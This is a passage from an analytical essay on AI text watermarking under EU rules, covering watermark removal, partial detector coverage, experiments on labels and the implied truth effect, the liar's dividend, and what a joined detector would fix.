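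The clearest public sign of resistance since August is demand for tools that remove marks. InfoQ reported that one free program, watermarks-remover, gained thousands of stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in less than a day. It deletes metadata and hidden characters and rewrites passages to disrupt statistical watermarks. Stars indicate interest rather than use, and many may have come from developers who were curious or who object to watermarks on principle. The program's popularity also suggests less migration to other models, since people who remove a mark can keep using the model they prefer.

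OpenAI's policy makes it possible to test whether watermarking reduces use by comparing countries. ChatGPT is largely the same product in France and Britain, but only the French version is supposed to add the watermark. If ChatGPT use grew more slowly in EU countries than in similar countries elsewhere after the rollout, and the gap had not existed before, the watermark would be a plausible cause. This is a better test than comparing user numbers before and after August, because providers also released new models and changed prices in the meantime. The rollout began only in October, so any effect has had little time to appear. The same comparison isn't possible for Claude, because Anthropic marks its text worldwide.

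Even if overall use changes little, a large share of the people whom a checker most wants to catch could switch to unmarked models. Most users have no reason to avoid a watermark, but a student who plans to cheat does. Suppose a checker can test for a mark in 60% of AI text, and the users who produce half of that text switch to an unmarked model. Coverage falls to 30%, and in the example where AI wrote half of all texts, the chance of AI authorship after a negative result rises from 34% to 43%.

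The result is almost the same if those people stay with their provider and strip the mark, which an open-weight model can do without adding a mark of its own. Coverage, measured on the original output, stays at 60%, but the detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, so the chance is again about 43%.

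## Does partial provenance help or harm trust?

A detector that covers only part of all AI text gives a checker limited information, but its results can still change what people believe. Whether this builds trust depends on what trust means. It could refer to:

- how strongly readers believe a given text
- how accurate their beliefs are
- how much confidence people have in the checking system
- how fairly the system treats writers

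A measure can improve one of these and worsen another. Suppose a newspaper receives 100 letters, 20 of them written by AI. It can test for one provider's watermark, which five of the AI letters carry, and it labels every letter the detector flags. With an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, it labels about five letters. AI wrote four of them, and a person probably wrote the fifth. AI also wrote about 16 of the 95 unlabeled letters.

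If readers used to suspect, correctly, that AI wrote about one in five letters, and now assume that a person wrote every unlabelled letter, they trust the letters page more but have less accurate beliefs about most of the letters. The fifth writer has been treated unfairly, regardless of how the labels affect everyone else.

### What partial coverage can still achieve

The simplest argument for a partial system is that some reliable positive results are better than none. In the earlier example with 20% coverage, 94% of the flagged texts were AI-written. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that provenance can raise confidence in verified content even if most content stays unverified. It recommends starting where authenticity matters most, such as official announcements and election information.

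That argument is stronger for signed files than for watermarks. An election office wants people to recognise its announcements, so it has good reason to sign them. People who pass off AI text as their own want to hide its source, and they can switch models or rewrite the text to avoid detection. The texts that a watermark detector flags may therefore come mostly from people who weren't hiding anything, in which case even correct results would do little to stop deception.

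Partial coverage is more useful against large campaigns, because investigators can combine many texts. In the green-list example, a single 50-token post has an expected z of about 2.1, too low to be good evidence. If investigators join 1,000 such posts into one file, the expected z is about 67. Even if only a tenth of the posts carry the mark, the expected z is still about 6.7, provided the posts are not near copies of each other. Investigators also learn from a positive result which company to ask for records. In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) oppose visible labels based on watermarks but accept that watermarks suit this kind of work.

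But signatories of the EU Code don't have to watermark outputs shorter than 200 tokens. A campaign that generates each post separately could therefore use a participating provider's model without leaving a watermark. A well-funded operator could also run an open-weight model. Combining posts works best against careless operators, such as those who ask a chatbot for fifty posts at once and paste them in unchanged.

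Separate keys limit the technical damage of a leak to one provider. The loss of confidence may still spread, since people who read that someone has forged Claude's watermark may stop believing results about ChatGPT too. Providers would keep the technical protection even if they shared a query interface, because each would still hold its own key.

Fragmentation also has a political advantage, because no single company or government controls all verification. If one provider blocks a newspaper or gives in to government pressure, the others can still check text for their own watermarks. But each provider has a monopoly on checking its own watermark, so the fact-checker in Warsaw can't ask OpenAI for a second opinion on Anthropic's result. Though anyone can verify a Content Credential, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that the C2PA specifications should, but currently do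 not, guarantee that two conforming validators agree on whether a claim is valid.

### Do unlabelled texts seem more human?

The best-known evidence that incomplete labelling can mislead people comes from fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 news headlines, half true and half false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw six of the twelve false headlines marked "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Participants rated the accuracy of each headline, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

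The warnings lowered the average rating of the headlines that carried them from 0.220 to 0.187. But the rating of false headlines without a warning rose from 0.220 to 0.229, and that of true headlines rose from 0.530 to 0.542. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the headline.

The effect was larger in a second experiment, in which 1,568 people said whether they would share each headline. With no labels on the headlines, participants would have shared 29.8% of the false ones. When the researchers stamped "FALSE" in red on three-quarters of the false headlines, participants would have shared 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the rest. Another group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines. In that group the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because a missing stamp now clearly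 meant that nobody had checked the headline.

The stamps still reduced the sharing of false headlines overall, to an average of about 21%. If both effects stayed the same size, stamps would increase total sharing of false headlines only when they covered less than about a third of them. Text watermarks could easily have coverage that low. But the effect on unstamped headlines should also shrink as coverage falls, because a missing stamp means less when most headlines are unchecked. Participants knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines.

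Pennycook and colleagues also used a mathematical model to show that the inference can be rational. If fact-checkers catch some false headlines, the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a headline is true. Similarly, a text with no detected watermark is slightly more likely to be human-written. Readers make a mistake when they lower their suspicion more than the detector's coverage justifies.

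Several recent experiments have tested for the same effect with AI labels, mostly on images. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with authentic photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Two groups saw a label on three of the six AI images, and a control group saw no labels. Participants then judged whether the event in each picture had happened.

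Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the images that carried them by about 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels on other images raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. Among unlabelled images, the increase was statistically significant for authentic photographs (0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1) but not for AI images (0.011). More trust in authentic photographs is harmless or even welcome, since the events they show did happen. It would be dangerous if people also trusted unlabelled AI images more, but the experiment was too small to measure that effect well.

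*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a larger pair of experiments with 11,044 respondents, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this for political images, with a total effect close to zero. The total seems to be small because labels make unlabelled AI images look more authentic but also make people more sceptical in general.

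There is less evidence for text, and it is weaker. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran an experiment with nearly 2,000 Americans in which one condition labelled only four of eight AI-written headlines. Altay and Gilardi found no spillover to unlabelled headlines, according to Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*.

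People can also judge a text less favourably when its source isn't disclosed. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants preferred comments with any disclosed source, even AI alone, to comments with no disclosure. Short stories without an author label also got the lowest ratings in *Know Your Author* (2026), although the differences were small and not statistically significant. Those stories had no author line, which may have looked odd. People who expect a label may distrust a text that lacks one, while a missing label may reassure people who expect labels only on AI content.

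On this evidence, incomplete labelling probably makes unlabelled images seem slightly more authentic, but the same may not be true of text.

### When labels make judgements less accurate

Even complete labelling can mislead people if they treat the origin of a text or image as evidence of whether it is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this with 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Each participant saw 24 social media posts and said whether they believed the claim in each. Half the claims were true and half false, and half the images were AI-generated and half human-made. One group saw no labels, and another saw correct labels on every AI image. In a third group, one in three posts of each kind was mislabelled.

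Participants recognised 84.9% of false claims with AI images as false when the images were labelled, compared with 82.1% when they were not. But participants in the two groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The standard measure of this ability is d′, which is zero for guessing. It was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

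The group with correct labels did no better on posts with human-made photographs than the group with errors, so the mistake with these photographs did not depend on missing labels, and more coverage would not solve it. An old photograph with a false caption is misleading even when it is correctly labeled, and watermark tests do not flag a lie that a person wrote.

In another experiment, with more than 400 participants, an AI label had a similar effect on science posts. It could make false posts seem more credible and correct ones less so, according to the news site The Debrief. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a UK study of how people judged an article, found that the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but did not make people more worried about misinformation in general. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*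 (2025) tested AI-written arguments about public policy on 1,601 Americans and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between an AI label, a human label and no label. The effect of a label depends on the kind of text and on what the researchers ask readers to judge.

Content Credentials carry a similar risk. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with provenance indicators like C2PA's, in which participants confused the credibility of the indicator with that of the content. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that viewers may take a credible record of a file's history as proof that its content is true, and that wording, placement and the treatment of missing credentials all affect whether they do. C2PA was never meant to establish truth, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* says that misleading promotional material and public statements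 by some of its supporters have overstated what it does.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) looks for combinations of marks that allow high-confidence results, so that apps can avoid showing people confusing provenance information. For text, an app would show a valid signature but not a borderline watermark score. This rule is sensible for positive results, but readers would still have to work out what it means when the app shows nothing.

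### From visible labels to marks nobody sees

These experiments tested visible labels, but a text watermark has no direct effect on readers. It matters only once someone with access to the detector tests the text and acts on the result. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) used AI-altered posts without telling readers that AI was involved. Readers could not tell, and trust did not change significantly.

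There are at least three ways this could happen, and the experiments apply to them to different degrees:

- **A platform turns detection results into public labels.** This is close to what the experiments tested, so their results should carry over best here. At the moment, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists social media platforms among the groups eligible for its text detector.
- **A newspaper publishes the result of a check.** "We found no watermark" is more explicit than a missing label, and readers may take it more seriously. The experiments did not test this wording.
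- **A teacher or editor acts on a result privately.** She decides about one person after some thought, while participants in the experiments quickly rated a series of posts. Average effects on a rating scale cannot show how often such decisions would be wrong.

Closed detectors therefore have one accidental benefit. As long as few people can test text, few readers will see unmarked text next to labelled text, so they are unlikely to infer that the unmarked text is authentic. Opening the detectors would help the accused student but could strengthen this implied authenticity effect.

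The remedy that worked for headlines was a "TRUE" stamp on those that someone had checked and found accurate. It carries over only partly to AI text, because no watermark detector can justify a "human-written" stamp. A newspaper could instead label the texts it has tested and name the providers whose marks it looked for. It can also sign its own articles to show where they came from.

### Who draws suspicion

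If only some providers mark their text, a detected mark can harm their users but not those of other providers. Some Claude users have already reacted to this possibility. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported in August that some had cancelled their subscriptions. Their reasons included fear that someone would detect AI in their work, resentment of EU rules that apply worldwide, and concern about changes to sensitive documents such as contracts and medical records. None of the reports includes the number of cancellations, so it is unclear whether Anthropic lost a noticeable share of its customers.

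Bergmann (2026) argues in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* that these fears are misguided. The article appears on the website of IBM, which has signed the Code. He objects to the comparison with a "scarlet letter" because nobody can see the watermark without Anthropic's detector and a user can remove it by reworking the text. He also points out that Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 with almost no controversy, although the app now has a billion monthly users.

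The comparison with Gemini shows that people can accept a watermark, but not that they would accept detection. Google has never let the public test text for Gemini's mark, so its users had little reason to fear exposure. Anthropic announced its watermark prominently and invites schools, media organisations and others to apply to use its detector, so Claude users have more reason to expect that somebody will test their text.

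The chief executive of WRITER, a generative AI company, raised a different objection, claiming that the watermark treats all Claude text as Anthropic's property. Bergmann answers that Anthropic claims no such ownership, and that neither US nor EU law recognises an AI as an author who can hold copyright. He is right about ownership, but the complaint also reflects a commercial worry, since a business may not want its supplier to be able to recognise the text it publishes.

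Information Age reports that analysts at the research firm Gartner expect employees to turn to AI tools their employers have not approved. T. J. Thomson, who studies digital media at RMIT University in Melbourne, told the magazine he did not expect ordinary people to change how they use AI at this early stage, though technically skilled users might edit the text or choose models without a watermark. He considers it a major problem that detectors don't work across platforms, and expects checking to remain "piecemeal" until they do.

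### Human text that AI only edited

The most common worry is about people who write a text themselves and use AI to improve it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned communications staff that a press release could carry an AI mark even if they only used Claude to clean it up, translate it or format it. As with the historian's article, the risk is real for translation but small for light proofreading.

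*Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text*, in the education technology publication Campus Technology, reported similar concerns among Claude users but did not report that any school had used the detector or changed its rules. For publishers, Germani and Spitale mention that academic journals could use watermarks to flag undisclosed AI help, but this too is only a possible use. Information Age, Axios and Campus Technology do not describe anyone wrongly harmed by a watermark result.

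Höltervennhoff and colleagues recount that Meta labelled some pictures "Made with AI", then hurriedly changed the wording to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. The complaints came quickly because people could see the labels, whereas a writer whose text fails a private check may never learn why an editor rejected it.

Experiments support the fear that readers will misunderstand a mark on edited text. In the study by Altay and Gilardi, an AI label lowered belief in headlines or willingness to share them by 2.66 percentage points on average, compared with 9.33 points for a "false" label. It made no difference whether the headline was true or whether a person had written it. In a second experiment, some participants read an explanation of the label:

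| Explanation of "AI-generated" | Did the label make people more sceptical? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| AI improved the clarity and adapted the style | No |
| AI wrote a first draft | No |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | Yes |

So when people get no explanation, they assume that AI did everything. Other studies find that the degree of AI involvement matters. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers who knew how each research abstract was produced rated human-written and AI-edited abstracts above AI-generated ones. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study of 261 people, found that disclosing AI authorship made a writer seem less trustworthy, caring and competent, but the effect was smaller if human effort remained visible.

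An explanation could therefore protect writers, but a detector cannot supply it. Germani and Spitale object that watermarks are all-or-nothing and do not reflect how much a person contributed. In fact, editing weakens the signal gradually, but the objection holds for a detector that answers only yes or no. Even a detailed score would not show who supplied the research or the argument.

They propose that writers describe how they used AI, as they do in their own paper. An honest account would give readers what the experiments suggest they need, though a dishonest writer can leave it out. Disclosure and detection could work together if an editor treated a detected mark as a reason to ask the writer what the AI did, rather than as the answer.

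Removing watermarks would not end the suspicion either. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, readers can suspect any title when AI-written and human-written books are sold side by side without verifiable provenance. The paper relates this to the "replicant effect", in which people trust suspected AI text less when they believe it is mixed with human writing. Marks that reliably identified AI text could clear some human writers of suspicion, but with partial coverage, a negative test is too weak as evidence to do so.

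### Real text dismissed as AI-made

Someone embarrassed by a genuine document can claim that AI wrote it. Researchers call the advantage this gives dishonest people the liar's dividend. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes how more synthetic content makes it easier to deny authentic evidence and so avoid accountability.

Suppose the newspaper editor publishes her leaked memo and the company says it is an AI fabrication. If every detector finds nothing, the company can reply that the forger used an open-weight model. If a detector finds Claude's watermark, the company will present it as proof of fabrication, although the source may only have asked Claude to translate the memo or remove identifying phrases. An opponent could also have forged the watermark. Neither result shows whether the company wrote the original memo.

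Watermarks may make such denials more convincing because a detection result sounds more scientific than a bare accusation. Closed detectors make this worse because most readers cannot run the test. A proof or an independent audit could confirm that the provider ran the detector correctly, but neither could show what the source had asked Claude to do.

A mistaken belief that something is AI-made can hurt its publisher. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was AI-made. Those who thought the image was AI-made rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower and were less interested in its newsletter by a similar margin, even when the photograph was real. Labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs. The researchers assigned images and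 labels at random but not beliefs, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been more likely to suspect its picture. The experiment tested images, and a false accusation about a text might have a larger or smaller effect.

Newsrooms have better defences against a false denial than a watermark test. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* describes verification as tracing the first publication, examining the source and any metadata, and comparing the content with independent evidence. The editor could look for an earlier copy of the memo, check its details against other records, or find a second employee who received it. This evidence would help the editor judge the company's denial whichever tool the source had used.

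### What a joined detector would fix

Fragmentation causes some of these problems, but others come from watermarking itself or from unmarked text. The table shows what would happen to each problem if participating providers joined their detectors without changing how their models mark text.

| Problem | Main cause | With a joined detector |
|---|---|---|
| A checker misses a mark because she did not ask the right provider | Fragmentation | Disappears for participating providers |
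| False positives add up over separate checks | Fragmentation | Largely disappears if the operator corrects for them |
| Some people can test text and others cannot | Access rules | Remains unless the joint service is open |
| A writer cannot repeat or contest a test | Secrecy | Remains unless the service allows it |
| Unmarked text seems human | Incomplete coverage | Remains, and could grow |
| Users of marked models draw suspicion that others escape | Uneven marking | Remains where models or products carry no mark |
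| Human text carries a mark after AI editing or translation | Watermarking | Remains |
| Someone forges a mark | Watermarking | Remains |
| People dismiss real text as AI-made | Uncertainty about AI content in general | Remains |

The first two problems are serious for anyone who checks text regularly. Joining the detectors would also give each checker more coverage. In the earlier example, where AI wrote half of all texts, raising coverage from 20% to 60% would lower the chance that a text that tested negative is AI-written from 46% to 34%.

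Readers might nevertheless end up with less accurate beliefs. Suppose they ignore a negative result from one provider and put the chance that a text is AI-written at 50%. They are off by only four points. If they then hear that "ten detectors found nothing" and lower their estimate to 10%, they are off by 24 points, even though the test has improved. How people would react to such a message is unknown, but in the experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, about a fifth of those asked took even the absence of a warning as a sign of verification. A joint service should therefore report which providers it tested for and state that much AI text has no mark it can find.

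Joining detectors would make treatment fairer only where providers mark their text in the same way. In the earlier example of the two London students, a school using a joint service would still normally catch the student who used Claude but not the one who used ChatGPT.
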